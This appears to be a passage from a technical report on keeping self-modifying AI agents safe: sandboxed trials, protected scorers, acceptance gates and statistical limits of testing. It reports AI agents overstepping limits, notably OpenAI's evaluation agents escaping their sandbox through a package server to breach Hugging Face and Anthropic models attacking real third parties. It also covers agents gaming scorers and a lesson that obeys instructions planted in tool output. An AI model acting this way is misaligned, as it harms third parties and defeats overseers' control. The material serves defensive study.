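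| Contaminated tests | A high score, often a perfect one | Testing on independent tasks and reading the change for security |

An unsafe example is in principle the easiest to find, because the harmful step is usually written in the skill, but it may look like a normal part of the work. Mao and colleagues had a judge model rate, from 1 to 5, how legitimate the unsafe steps would appear to a reviewer. The average for two learning methods on OpenClaw was 3.9. Reviewers who read only the skill may mistake an unsafe step for a team convention. If they also see the original request, they can ask whether the team ever agreed to it.

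Contamination can be just as easy to see in the text. The agents in Roesner and Kohno's experiments wrote their insecure habits into ordinary instructions or short tools, which a programmer could read. But the change also raises the agent's score, so a reviewer who removes it will see the agent fail tasks that it used to pass. This pressure swayed the AI reviewers. Reading the change helps only if the reviewer can reject it despite its score.

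An overgeneralised lesson may look harmless to a reviewer. "Archive messages that have gone a week without a reply" is sensible advice for one mailbox, and the reviewer has to imagine another mailbox to see the risk. The drift that Zhao and colleagues measured is even harder to spot, because each stored lesson can be correct and suitably narrow while the lessons together make the agent less likely to refuse. An operator who approves lessons one at a time would have to retest the whole agent to notice the drift.

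## Isolating a trial run

Retesting an agent means running changes with unknown effects, so operators try to do it where a mistake can damage only disposable copies. They usually build an empty environment, run the trial inside it and delete the environment afterwards. Each step limits a different kind of side effect.

### A trial from start to finish

1. **Start a fresh environment.** The operator's software creates a new container or virtual machine from a saved image. A container shares the core of the host computer's operating system, while a virtual machine runs its own, which puts one more barrier between the trial and the host. A fresh start keeps files and processes left over from one trial from affecting the next. This can fail for mundane reasons. Ganesan once launched two autonomous jobs in the same second, and both received the same session directory. Ganesan cancelled them and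 added a random suffix to later session names.

2. **Make the files read-only.** The candidate can read what it needs but can write only to one folder, so it can't alter its inputs or the host's files. A size limit on that folder would have contained the AI Scientist's excess checkpoints. Read-only access does not keep anything secret, so files that the candidate must not see have to stay out of the environment altogether.

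3. **Leave out credentials.** With passwords or keys, a faulty candidate could act in the operator's name. An agent does need a key to reach its language model, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends keeping that key outside the environment. A small relay program can hold it and add it to each request.

4. **Switch off the network, or allow only a few destinations.** This limits leaks, unwanted messages and damage to other people's systems. For cybersecurity tests, Anthropic recommends allowing only the connection to the model and checking the setting before every evaluation.

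5. **Cap time, memory, processes and spending.** A cap on processes would have contained the AI Scientist's code that kept launching itself. The caps must work from outside the environment, where the candidate can't edit them. The Infinity Machine got its spending cap after one proposer ran for 40 minutes, used 2.1 million tokens (pieces of text) of input and cost $7.15, which pushed a $10 session to $13.88. The system checks the cap before each call to the model, so a run can still overshoot by the cost of one call.

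6. **Collect the results from outside.** The operator's software copies the output and scores it in a second environment, using its own record of what ran, so a fake test log doesn't count as evidence. The software should save results during the run because a cap can end it at any moment. The Infinity Machine at first discarded a proposer's work when it reached the limit on steps, and now keeps the last state.

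7. **Destroy the environment.** This removes background processes and altered files. The operator needs to store the logs elsewhere first. If something may have broken out, the environment is evidence, and the operator should preserve it until someone has examined it.

### The protected core

These steps protect everything outside the trial, but the operator also has to keep the agent from tampering with the result. The scorer, hidden tests, budget and gate therefore belong in a protected core outside the trial. This idea goes back to EURISKO, which had some code it could not modify.

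The Infinity Machine keeps its scorers, hidden data and kernel code out of an agent's environment, so a running agent can't read or change them. When the meta agent proposes an edit, the kernel inspects it before grading it. The edit may change at most 12 files, all of them in the genome, and every kernel file must be byte-for-byte identical to the original.

The kernel has to inspect an edit before the system grades it. Suppose an edit improves a prompt and also changes one digit in the scorer. If the system graded the edit first, the altered scorer would produce the grade, and a high score would not be reliable evidence of improvement. Inspecting first also lets the kernel reject the whole edit without paying for a test. Grading the playbook that the system had written for itself took 57 minutes and cost $8.22.

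This rule also blocks genuine repairs. In the sorting-network run, where the score rewarded worse results, an agent that understood the mistake could have reported it but not corrected it. That seems an acceptable drawback, because comparing files cannot distinguish a repair to the scorer from an attempt to cheat.

Researchers can partly choose how much of a system to protect from modification. In the main Hyperagents experiments, Zhang and colleagues fixed the evaluator, the task data, the language model, the number of iterations and the rule for choosing parents. They note that every real system has some fixed boundary, even if it is only the hardware. In a side experiment, they let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. The median score across the paper-review and robotics tests was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice throughout and 0.532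 for the researchers' own rule. The differences were not statistically significant, so there is no sign in this experiment that protecting the rule held the system back.

A protected core doesn't help when the scorer is faulty, as in the Infinity Machine's gaming incidents. Zhang and colleagues also warn that hiding the test tasks doesn't stop an agent from gaming the tasks used during the search.

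### Isolation in three research systems

The Infinity Machine, Hyperagents and the Mendel Gödel Machine all run their agents in containers or similar sandboxes, but they differ in what the agents can access.

| | Infinity Machine | Hyperagents | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Off by default; on for two phases of autonomous mode | No general access, but a mirror of common software packages | None |
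| Files | Read-only system files; one folder for solutions | Restricted workspace | Read-only access to the host's files |
| Kept from the agents | Scorers, hidden data, credentials | Test tasks | Private tests and their results |
| Limits | About an hour and $4 per run by default | Time, memory and computing power | 200 task evaluations per search in the main experiments |

The Mendel Gödel Machine has the strictest network rule. It also withholds the private tests during the search, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine let its diagnosis model read them. *Mendel Gödel Machine* calls for a new safety review before anyone gives such an agent access to production systems, outside services or writable storage beyond its container. A bad edit can persist in descendants, and wider access could let its effects spread in ways that are hard to trace or reverse.

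Hyperagents uses a package mirror, a server that holds copies of common software, so that an agent can install what it needs without contacting the internet. This is a sensible compromise for many trials, but it leaves the agent one service it can reach and perhaps exploit. OpenAI used a similar arrangement in the tests that went wrong in 2026.

The table lists the safeguards the designers installed but doesn't show how well they would work. Zhang and colleagues expect their safeguards to come under strain as self-improving systems become more capable.

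### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, and ran the models without the safeguards used in its products so that the scores would reflect their full ability. The agents worked in containers without direct internet access, but they could install packages through an internal server.

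The agents found previously unknown flaws in that server and used them to reach the internet. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that the agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might host them. An internal research model carried out most of the activity, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

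OpenAI had received several warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs began leaving each other notes on the package server, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet | An internal team saw some of this, but the leaders of incident response did not learn its significance |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
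| 4–5 July | Agent activity overloaded the server, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the server offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known flaws |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed | – |
| 8–9 July | Agents reached the internet again through another flaw | No one noticed at the time |

Each agent started in its own container, but the shared server kept notes and files between runs. The skill experiment by Mao and colleagues had the same weakness. It used fresh containers, but harmful instructions survived in a shared library.

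Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about other agent activity inside OpenAI's network started an investigation. The following day, OpenAI found stolen credentials that matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI thus connected its tests to the break-in, which had ended a week earlier. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account, and METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026).

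Impossible tasks seem to have contributed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join in. Training had made the problem worse because it rewarded some agents that completed tasks by probing their surroundings in ways OpenAI had not intended.

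OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, removed the package server from its research containers and stopped all use of the internal model. It now requires virtual machines for high-risk code, with two independent layers of network restrictions, so that a flaw in one service should not let agents escape. It also monitors the agents' reasoning in more of its training and testing. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

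The alert on 27 June reached staff and the test continued, so an earlier alert might not have been enough. The change in procedure may therefore matter more than the new monitor. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first results, and Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from another computer. Irregular, the company behind the kelp experiment, provided the environments.

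According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't limit where the models could look. As in OpenAI's tests, the models ran without the usual product safeguards.

| Model | Consequence | How the model treated the target |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
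| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took user data from a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that 15 real systems ran, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's systems | Stopped when it realised that the target was real |

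Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents in 141,006 runs. The first two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed a set of runs. These included the Opus 4.6 incident from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

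The three incidents in the first review came from six runs, or about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a rehearsal of 1,000 runs would have only a 4% chance of revealing a problem. Testing whether the environment can reach the internet is far quicker than waiting for a model to do something harmful with the connection.

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to make that check before every evaluation and to confirm that each task has a solution. Before the evaluation, the tested model should also try to escape from the sandbox, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. It should be instructed to stop and report if it succeeds. In Anthropic's internal tests, a monitor can block a suspected escape before the action runs, end the task and alert a person.

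Prompts should also state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the claim is false, as it was here, a model may mistake real systems for simulated ones. The instruction still applies if the sandbox fails to block access. Hyperagents uses the form that Anthropic advises against, telling agents that they have no internet access through its command tool.

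### Barriers, settings and the model's choice

OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, while Anthropic's models faced none because someone had left the connection open. These failures need different remedies. Checking the settings would have exposed the open connection, but not an unknown flaw in OpenAI's package server. Extra layers of isolation protect better against an unknown flaw, provided they don't all depend on the same service.

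In both cases, the models also chose to keep going, and people disagree about how much weight to give that choice. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend), based partly on the models' statements that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its assessment, concluding that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

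Anthropic reached this view partly by restarting the models from points in the original runs and changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that the environment was real was unambiguous. Stronger but still ambiguous evidence did not meaningfully change its behaviour. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model had stopped in the original run but continued in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

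In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar treats OpenAI's incident mainly as a failure of containment. McKerchar argues that long-established security practices still determine the outcome, and draws the same lesson from Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic partly agrees, as it still believes proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents.

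OpenAI calls its agents' behaviour misaligned and is changing both its training and its network. In preliminary experiments, adding the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products reduced the agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The model's weights were the same, so much of this behaviour depended on how OpenAI had set up the test.

The case for containment is strong in Anthropic's incidents, because closing one connection would have stopped all four models, even though they reasoned about their targets in different ways. The case is weaker in OpenAI's, where the network was closed as intended but the agents kept looking for a way through. A less persistent model might not have exploited the flaws in the server.

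An operator who uses someone else's model usually can't retrain it before a trial, but can check the network, remove impossible tasks and state the limits. Relying on the model's restraint would be risky even with newer models. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%.

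### What stricter isolation costs

Those percentages are hard to interpret because the recreation was safe. The two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They might behave better with real targets, or they might wrongly assume that those are simulated too. A sealed test can't easily settle this, and tests with real services expose other people to harm. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's guidance still allows internet access for some tests of unreleased models, if Anthropic and the tester determine that they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its limits.

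Turning off the network also limits what more ordinary trials can test. An operator can install the necessary packages in advance, but then can't see whether the agent would have chosen the right package. A package mirror preserves that test but adds a server that the operator has to defend.

Some tasks need current information. In the first autonomous run of the Infinity Machine, an auditor with internet access found that the scout's task cited an out-of-date record. Without that check, the system could have reported a false discovery. In a later run, two literature services limited requests, so the scout and auditor could not search properly, and the system accepted the task based on a single web page. Ganesan reduces the exposure by allowing internet access only while agents choose and audit a task. The network is off during the search for solutions and the final check.

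Isolation can cause the behaviour it is meant to contain. OpenAI traces its agents' use of the package server to a training task in May in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online. The agent could not open the files because it had no internet access, so it tried to reach the internet through the server. An operator who cuts off a resource should also supply a local copy or remove the tasks that depend on it.

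Tight limits can also make a good change look bad. In the Infinity Machine, a fixed 2 GB memory limit stopped the evaluation of a valid solution to a quantum problem. Ganesan now sets limits separately for each task. Running the unmodified system under the same limits first would help an operator tell a faulty change from a shortage of memory or a missing file.

For morning-catchup, a reasonable trial would use a copy of the mailbox and an imitation mail server that records outgoing messages without delivering them. The user could then see which messages the skill archives and read its replies. The trial would not show how the skill handles an urgent message that arrives during the run, unless the user adds one. It also can't show how colleagues would respond to the replies. To learn more, the user could let the skill read new mail as it arrives but block it from sending, archiving or deleting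 anything.

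## Tests a change must pass before it is kept

When a trial ends, the operator has its scores, logs and costs, and must decide whether to keep the change. The gate for this decision is a series of checks, all of which the change must pass.

### The Infinity Machine's gate

Ganesan gave the Infinity Machine's gate four main checks:

1. **Files.** The change touches only files that agents may edit.
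2. **Seen tasks.** The score falls by no more than 0.03 on three tasks that are open to the system: parsing a data file, planning a short route and colouring a graph.
3. **Held-out tasks.** The same limit applies to two hidden tasks, merging intervals and packing items into bins.
4. **Cost.** The new version costs at most 1.5 times as much to run as the current one.

The allowance of 0.03 is for noise in the scores.

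The gate has evaluated one change that the system derived from its own experience, the playbook mentioned earlier. The playbook contained four pieces of advice for agents, drawn from the notes of 16 research runs: to try approaches that earlier runs had not tried, to check that a stand-in measure tracks the real score, to test an idea for about a minute before committing substantial resources to it, and to use the checking tool supplied with the task.

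| Check | Current version | With the playbook | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen tasks | 0.927 | 0.944 | At least 0.897 | Pass |
| Held-out tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | At least 0.970 | Pass |
| Cost | $2.72 | $5.50 | At most $4.08 | Fail |

The playbook cost 2.02 times as much because it made the agent run more experiments. Ganesan considers the 0.017 gain within the noise because each task ran with only one random seed, and leaves open whether such a gain would be worth twice the cost.

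The five tasks also limit what this verdict can show. The current version already had a perfect score on the hidden tasks, so the change could lower the score but not raise it. The advice also came from long research problems, while the gate tested it on short programming exercises. An agent writing a file parser has little use for advice about piloting a mathematical search, so the test is weak evidence about whether the playbook would have helped with research.

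The gate compares each change with the current version, so the cost increases and score losses it allows can add up. Five accepted changes that each raise the cost by half would make the system 7.6 times as expensive as the original. Ten accepted changes that each lower the score on the hidden tasks by 0.03 would lower it by 0.3 in total. An operator can prevent this by also comparing each candidate with a fixed earlier version.

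### Looking for cases where a lesson fails

The Infinity Machine runs the same five tasks for every change. Tang and colleagues' method, Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution, instead uses tests chosen for each lesson that an agent proposes to save. The method grew out of their diagnostic study of lessons that agents apply too broadly. That study included a set of lessons picked with hindsight because they had helped without doing harm. No agent could make that selection in advance, so the gate is meant to approximate it by testing.

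Each lesson has a condition for using it, a change in behaviour, an expected effect and a program that can check the result. For example, a lesson about round-trip flights applies when the user has given both dates. The agent should then select round-trip mode and fill in both dates, and the expected effect is a booking record with two valid flights.

The system applies the lesson temporarily and runs the agent with and without it on three sets of tasks. By default there are 8 target tasks, where the lesson should help, 16 counterexamples, where it might go wrong, and 16 tasks that the agent could already solve. For each task x, the effect of the lesson is

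```
Δ(x) = score with the lesson - score without it
```

The system keeps the lesson only if all three of these conditions hold:

```
G = average of Δ(x) over the target tasks            G ≥ η = 0.03
P = share of counterexamples on which it fails       P ≤ δ = 0.05
D = average loss over the tasks already solved       D ≤ β = 0.01
```

A lesson fails on a counterexample if the score drops or the expected effect does not appear. In D, a loss counts in full and a gain counts as zero, so an improvement on one solved task cannot offset a loss on another.

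The default limit of 5% allows no failures in 16, since one failure is 6.25%. If tasks are scored only as pass or fail, losing one of the 16 solved tasks also exceeds the default limit of 0.01.

The counterexamples come from old tasks, variations on the task that prompted the lesson, and new tasks written by a language model. Some lie at or just outside the edge of the lesson's condition, and others are decoys that resemble a target task but need different behaviour. The system picks those most likely to expose a fault. In one comparison, about eight tests chosen this way found roughly twice as many bad lessons as eight random ones.

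The system can try once to repair a lesson that meets the target for G but fails another requirement. If a narrower condition would separate most of the failures from the successes, the system narrows the lesson, builds new tests and applies the same limits. Otherwise it rejects the lesson.

### A lesson that fails, is narrowed and passes

Suppose the email agent from the earlier examples proposes saving "Archive messages that have gone a week without a reply" to its memory. The table uses invented results, with each task marked as passed or failed.

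| Measure | Limit | Original lesson | Narrowed lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, 8 target tasks | At least 0.03 | (7 - 4) / 8 = 0.375 | (6 - 4) / 8 = 0.25 |
| P, 16 counterexamples | At most 0.05 | 4 / 16 = 0.25 | 0 / 16 = 0 |
| D, 16 solved tasks | At most 0.01 | 1 / 16 = 0.0625 | 0 / 16 = 0 |

The original lesson raises the number of target tasks solved from four to seven. But it also makes the system archive complaints in a shared mailbox and an unanswered message from the user's manager, so it fails on P and D. All the failures involve messages from people who expect an answer, so the system limits the lesson to newsletters in the user's own mailbox. The new version helps with fewer tasks but passes all three checks.

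A calendar lesson in the paper followed the same course. The lesson was to edit an existing event whenever a request mentioned rescheduling, and it failed on 3 of 16 counterexamples, such as requests to create a second event. After the system limited the lesson to requests to change the time of a single matching event, it had no failures, but its average gain fell from 10.4 to 7.6 percentage points.

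Another lesson told the agent to obey urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. This improved performance on several target tasks but failed on 5 of 16 counterexamples, some of which contained planted instructions. No narrower condition separated the good cases from the bad ones well enough, so the system rejected the lesson.

### Did the counterexamples help?

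Tang and colleagues compared the full method with versions that each lacked one part, and with other ways of learning from experience. They counted an accepted lesson as harmful if it made the agent worse on held-out tasks. All rows below use the model DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Method | Average gain | Failures on counterexamples | Harmful lessons among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 12.9% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
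| No narrowing | 10.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| No check on solved tasks | 12.2% | 8.9% | 8.1% |
| A language model judges instead of a program | 10.1% | 13.8% | 9.4% |
| No counterexamples | 11.7% | 18.6% | 10.6% |
| Lessons as free text | 9.2% | 16.7% | 11.3% |
| ACE, which keeps revising a playbook | 10.8% | 11.6% | 7.9% |

Removing the counterexamples almost tripled the rate of harmful lessons but lowered the average gain so little that an operator who looked only at the gain would hardly have noticed. In one run, the gate accepted 104 of 380 candidates and rejected 101 others that had met the improvement target but failed on an average of 22.8% of their counterexamples.

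Agents with the full method also solved more tasks. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday work with apps, they averaged 78.8%, compared with 68.2% for ACE. The models in these experiments are now old, so the comparison between methods is more useful than the scores.

The 3.6% figure needs some caution. The same paper's breakdown by benchmark gives rates of harmful lessons from 1.9% to 13.1%, and ten of the fourteen rates are above 3.6%. The paper does not explain how these rates fit with the overall figure. They were lowest in mathematics and short programming tasks, where a program can check the answer exactly, and highest in tests of long-term memory.

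The result for the language-model judge is relevant to methods that use one to decide whether a change passes. One such method is SkillPivot, described in *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (Feng, Wang and Sun, 2026). It finds the step where a failed attempt went wrong, has a stronger model continue from there, and then proposes a small edit to the agent's skill. A language model compares the old and new text and scores the edit from 0 to 1 on whether it preserves useful rules, and again on whether the new advice applies beyond the cases that prompted it. The edit passes if both scores are at least 0.5.

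Such a review takes little work and can spot a deleted rule. But its threshold of 0.5 isn't a failure rate, and a reviewer can easily miss a bad interaction that only appears when the agent follows the skill. Tang and colleagues' method avoids this, but it needs tasks with checkable results. Doing 40 tests with and without the lesson also takes up to 80 runs for each candidate.

### What a clean test can establish

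The narrowed email lesson had no failures in 16 counterexamples, but its true failure rate could still be well above zero. If a change fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is

```
(1 - p)ⁿ
```

The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is the value at which a clean result has a 5% chance of occurring. At a higher failure rate, a clean result would be even less likely.

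| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For more than about 20 trials, 3/n is a good approximation. One failure in 20 trials raises the bound from 14% to about 22%.

So the email lesson could still fail on up to 17% of similar counterexamples. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% would take 59 tests without a failure. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter version of their gate that uses confidence bounds of this kind, but the gate in their experiments uses the raw failure rate. The guarantee also requires fresh tests after any narrowing, and it covers only the kinds of task the test generator produces. The failure rate in everyday use may be much lower than on the tests, though, because the system picks counterexamples for their difficulty.

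Repeating the same task is no substitute for testing on different tasks. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sample size is the number of independent tasks, while repeated runs only reduce the noise in each task's result. If an agent archives the same newsletter correctly 299 times, that is very little evidence of how it will handle other mail.

Proving a small improvement takes even more tasks. Wei and colleagues derive a rule for accepting a change when scores lie between 0 and 1. With N planned comparisons, m fresh tasks for each round and a total error probability of α, the gate accepts a change only if

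```
observed gain > √(2 × ln(N / α) / m)
```

The table shows how many tasks this requires when α is 5%.

| Observed gain | Tasks for 1 comparison | Tasks per round for 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 67 | 169 |
| 0.1 | 600 | 1,521 |
| 0.017 | About 20,700 | About 52,600 |

The Infinity Machine measured the gain of 0.017 on three tasks. The formula allows for the worst possible variation between tasks, so a practical test might need far fewer than 20,700 tasks, but three are far too few to distinguish such a small gain from luck.

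### How small risks add up

Even tests that are nearly always right will let a harmful change through if they accept enough changes. If each accepted change has a 1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 accepted changes is harmful.

At the 3.6% rate in Tang and colleagues' headline result, a system that kept 104 lessons would keep about four harmful ones on average. If errors were independent, the chance of keeping no harmful lessons would be about 2%. Real errors may not be independent, because several lessons can share a faulty assumption. Harmful lessons would then tend to occur together, but their expected number would stay the same.

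An operator can limit this risk by setting an error budget for the whole series of tests, as in the statistical Gödel machine. Wei and colleagues divide the budget evenly among all planned tests. With a budget of 5% and 100 tests, each test may have at most a 0.05% chance of wrongly accepting a change. The chance of wrongly accepting at least one change is then at most 5%, even if the errors are not independent.

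Dividing the budget evenly requires knowing the number of tests in advance, and an agent that keeps learning has no last test. The operator can instead give each test a smaller share than the one before. One simple rule gives test number k an error allowance of

```
α(k) = 0.05 / (k × (k + 1))
```

These allowances never add up to more than 5%, however long the series runs. The table lists how many failure-free trials each test would need to show that a change fails less than 1% of the time.

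| Test | Error allowance | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 368 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 766 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 1,216 |

The allowed chance of accepting a bad change shrinks about 5,000-fold between the first test and the hundredth, but the number of trials needed only roughly triples. Every test uses up part of the budget, even if it ends in rejection, because it could have accepted a bad change by luck. The budget limits only the risk of accepting changes that fail more than 1% of the time. A hundred changes that each fail slightly less often than that could still cause many failures together.

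The calculation also requires fresh tasks for every test. Suppose a system is tested on the same hidden tasks a hundred times. Each result affects which versions survive and what the system tries next, so later versions gradually become fitted to those tasks, even though the system never sees them. Wei and colleagues note that neither hiding the tasks nor correcting for the number of comparisons solves this problem. An operator needs new tasks or a statistical method designed for reused tasks.

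An agent's average score can rise even when it gets worse at one kind of task. If a change raises its scores on three kinds of old task by 0.05 each and lowers its score on a fourth by 0.10, the average over four equal groups rises by 0.0125. Wei and colleagues therefore distinguish a gain on the mixture of tasks from keeping each earlier ability. To protect the fourth group, an operator has to set a separate limit on its losses, and the losses allowed for each change add up over successive changes.

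### What Rice's theorem rules out

No checker can avoid all the uncertainty of testing by reading programs and working out whether they will ever do harm. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has a certain property, if the property depends only on what a program computes and some programs have it while others do not.

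A gate cannot always tell whether a change will delete mail. Take any program P that cannot touch the mailbox, and build a change that runs P and then deletes all the mail. The change deletes the mail if and only if P finishes. A gate that could always tell whether a change deletes mail could also tell whether any program P finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

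The theorem rules out a gate that accepts every safe program, rejects every unsafe one and always reaches an answer. It leaves several more limited gates possible:

- A gate can check the text of a change. Whether a file is identical to the original does not depend on what any program computes, so a simple comparison settles it.
- A gate can reject everything it can't verify, as a Gödel machine does, at the cost of missing some good changes.
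- A gate can restrict the programs. If a permission checker takes twelve yes-or-no inputs, keeps no memory and always finishes, there are only 4,096 cases, and a computer can test them all.
- An operator can restrict what a program is able to do. Without permission to delete mail, the change above is harmless to the mailbox whether or not P finishes.

The number of possible inputs and the difficulty of defining harm usually limit exact checks of language-model agents more than Rice's theorem does. A model that reads and writes texts of limited length performs a finite computation, so in principle someone could check every input. But even a short email has far more possible versions than any computer could test. An exact checker would also need a precise definition of harm, which is hard to write for something like an unsuitable reply.

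### When a learner can change what it is able to learn

The tests described so far check whether a change makes an agent better or worse now, but a change can also affect how well the agent learns later. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study what they call the utility-learning tension, in which a change that looks useful on the available evidence weakens the conditions for reliable learning.

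One example is a learner that sorts numbers into two groups according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative. A polynomial of degree d can change sign up to d times, so it can match any labelling of d + 1 points. With degree 9, the learner can fit any labels on ten examples, even labels assigned by coin flips, so a perfect fit to ten examples is no evidence that it has found a real pattern.

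The VC dimension of a set of rules, a standard measure of capacity, is the largest number of examples the rules can label in every possible way. Suppose a learner may raise the degree of the polynomials it fits whenever this improves its score. A higher degree never makes the best available fit worse and often improves it, so each increase can look justified, and without a cap the capacity can grow forever.

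The main theorem of Wang and colleagues concerns the set of all rules that a learner could reach through its own edits. Some fixed number of examples is enough to learn to a chosen accuracy and confidence, whatever the source of the data, if and only if this set has a finite VC dimension.

The theorem applies to the whole set because limiting each version separately does not work. If an agent holds only one fixed rule at a time, each version has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent that may swap that rule for any other can still fit any set of labels.

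Wang and colleagues propose a gate with two conditions. The new version must stay inside a family of rules with limited capacity, which the operator fixes before seeing the validation data. Its measured error must also fall by at least

```
2ε + τ
```

where ε is the largest likely error in each measurement and τ is the smallest improvement worth having. The old and new versions may each be mismeasured by ε, so subtracting 2ε leaves a real improvement of at least τ. This also limits the number of edits. If the error rate starts at 30%, the best rule in the family reaches 10% and τ is 2 percentage points, the gate can accept at most ten changes.

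Under these conditions the same validation data can be used for many tests, since the value of ε holds for every rule in the family at once. This is consistent with the warning about reuse by Wei and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues allow reuse only with a limit on what the learner may become, and a larger family requires more data from the start. The agent must also be unable to loosen the gate.

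### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes independent examples from a source that does not change. A deployed agent violates these assumptions, because its actions affect what it sees next and new users bring new tasks. The main results also consider only one kind of self-modification at a time. The proof that a learner will destroy its own guarantee also assumes that the learner always has an edit available that increases capacity without worsening the fit, and that its utility directly rewards capacity. Without such a reward, the learner can still lose the guarantee, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

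A system that loses the guarantee may still be able to learn. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often learn well from far less data than these worst-case bounds require. They claim that nobody can rely on this in general once a system can keep expanding what it chooses from.

For real agents, the amount of capacity may matter more than whether it is finite. Any computer with fixed storage can hold only a finite number of versions, so its capacity is finite. Suppose an agent has a frozen model and one editable skill file of 2,000 characters, or 16,000 bits. If it gives a fixed yes-or-no answer to each input for any given file, its VC dimension is at most 16,000. That satisfies the theorem, but a worst-case guarantee to within 0.1 would take on the order of 1.6 million examples, leaving out constant factors. A cap is useful only if it is small compared with the available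 data, and nobody has a good way to calculate one for a system with many files and tools.

### Whether an agent stays correctable

In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) extend the argument from learning in general to learning from human correction. They call an agent teachable if it can still take in new information from people after any series of permitted self-modifications. A correction should change the agent's behaviour in related cases as well as in the one corrected.

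Suppose a user tells the email agent that it should not have archived a customer's complaint. A useful correction would also stop it from archiving other complaints. But an agent that can store many exceptions can add one for that particular message and still archive the next complaint. In general, a few corrections have little influence on a learner that can fit each of them as a special case.

Wang and colleagues describe three ways self-modification could make an agent less teachable. The agent might lose the ability to represent a concept that a correction depends on, such as consent. It might give corrections less weight when it updates itself. Or it might start rejecting changes that would make it easier to correct. All three could happen without hostility. If corrections tend to lower an agent's score, a search for higher scores may favour versions that respond to them less.

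The 2025 theorem supports only part of this argument. It concerns capacity that grows without limit, so it applies to the agent that stores endless exceptions. An agent that has lost a concept has too little capacity of the relevant kind, and one that ignores corrections may have the same capacity as before. Both cases are plausible, but they do not follow from the theorem.

The direct evidence is also weak. In a small experiment, Wang and colleagues trained two copies of a simple classifier, stopping one at a fixed limit and letting the other continue. The two had almost the same accuracy, 91.7% and 91.5%. They then gave both copies the same correction and measured the improvement on related held-out examples, which was 0.0050 for the copy that stopped and 0.0044 for the other, with reported spreads of 0.0039 and 0.0033. The difference is much smaller than the variation, and neither classifier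 chose any changes to itself.

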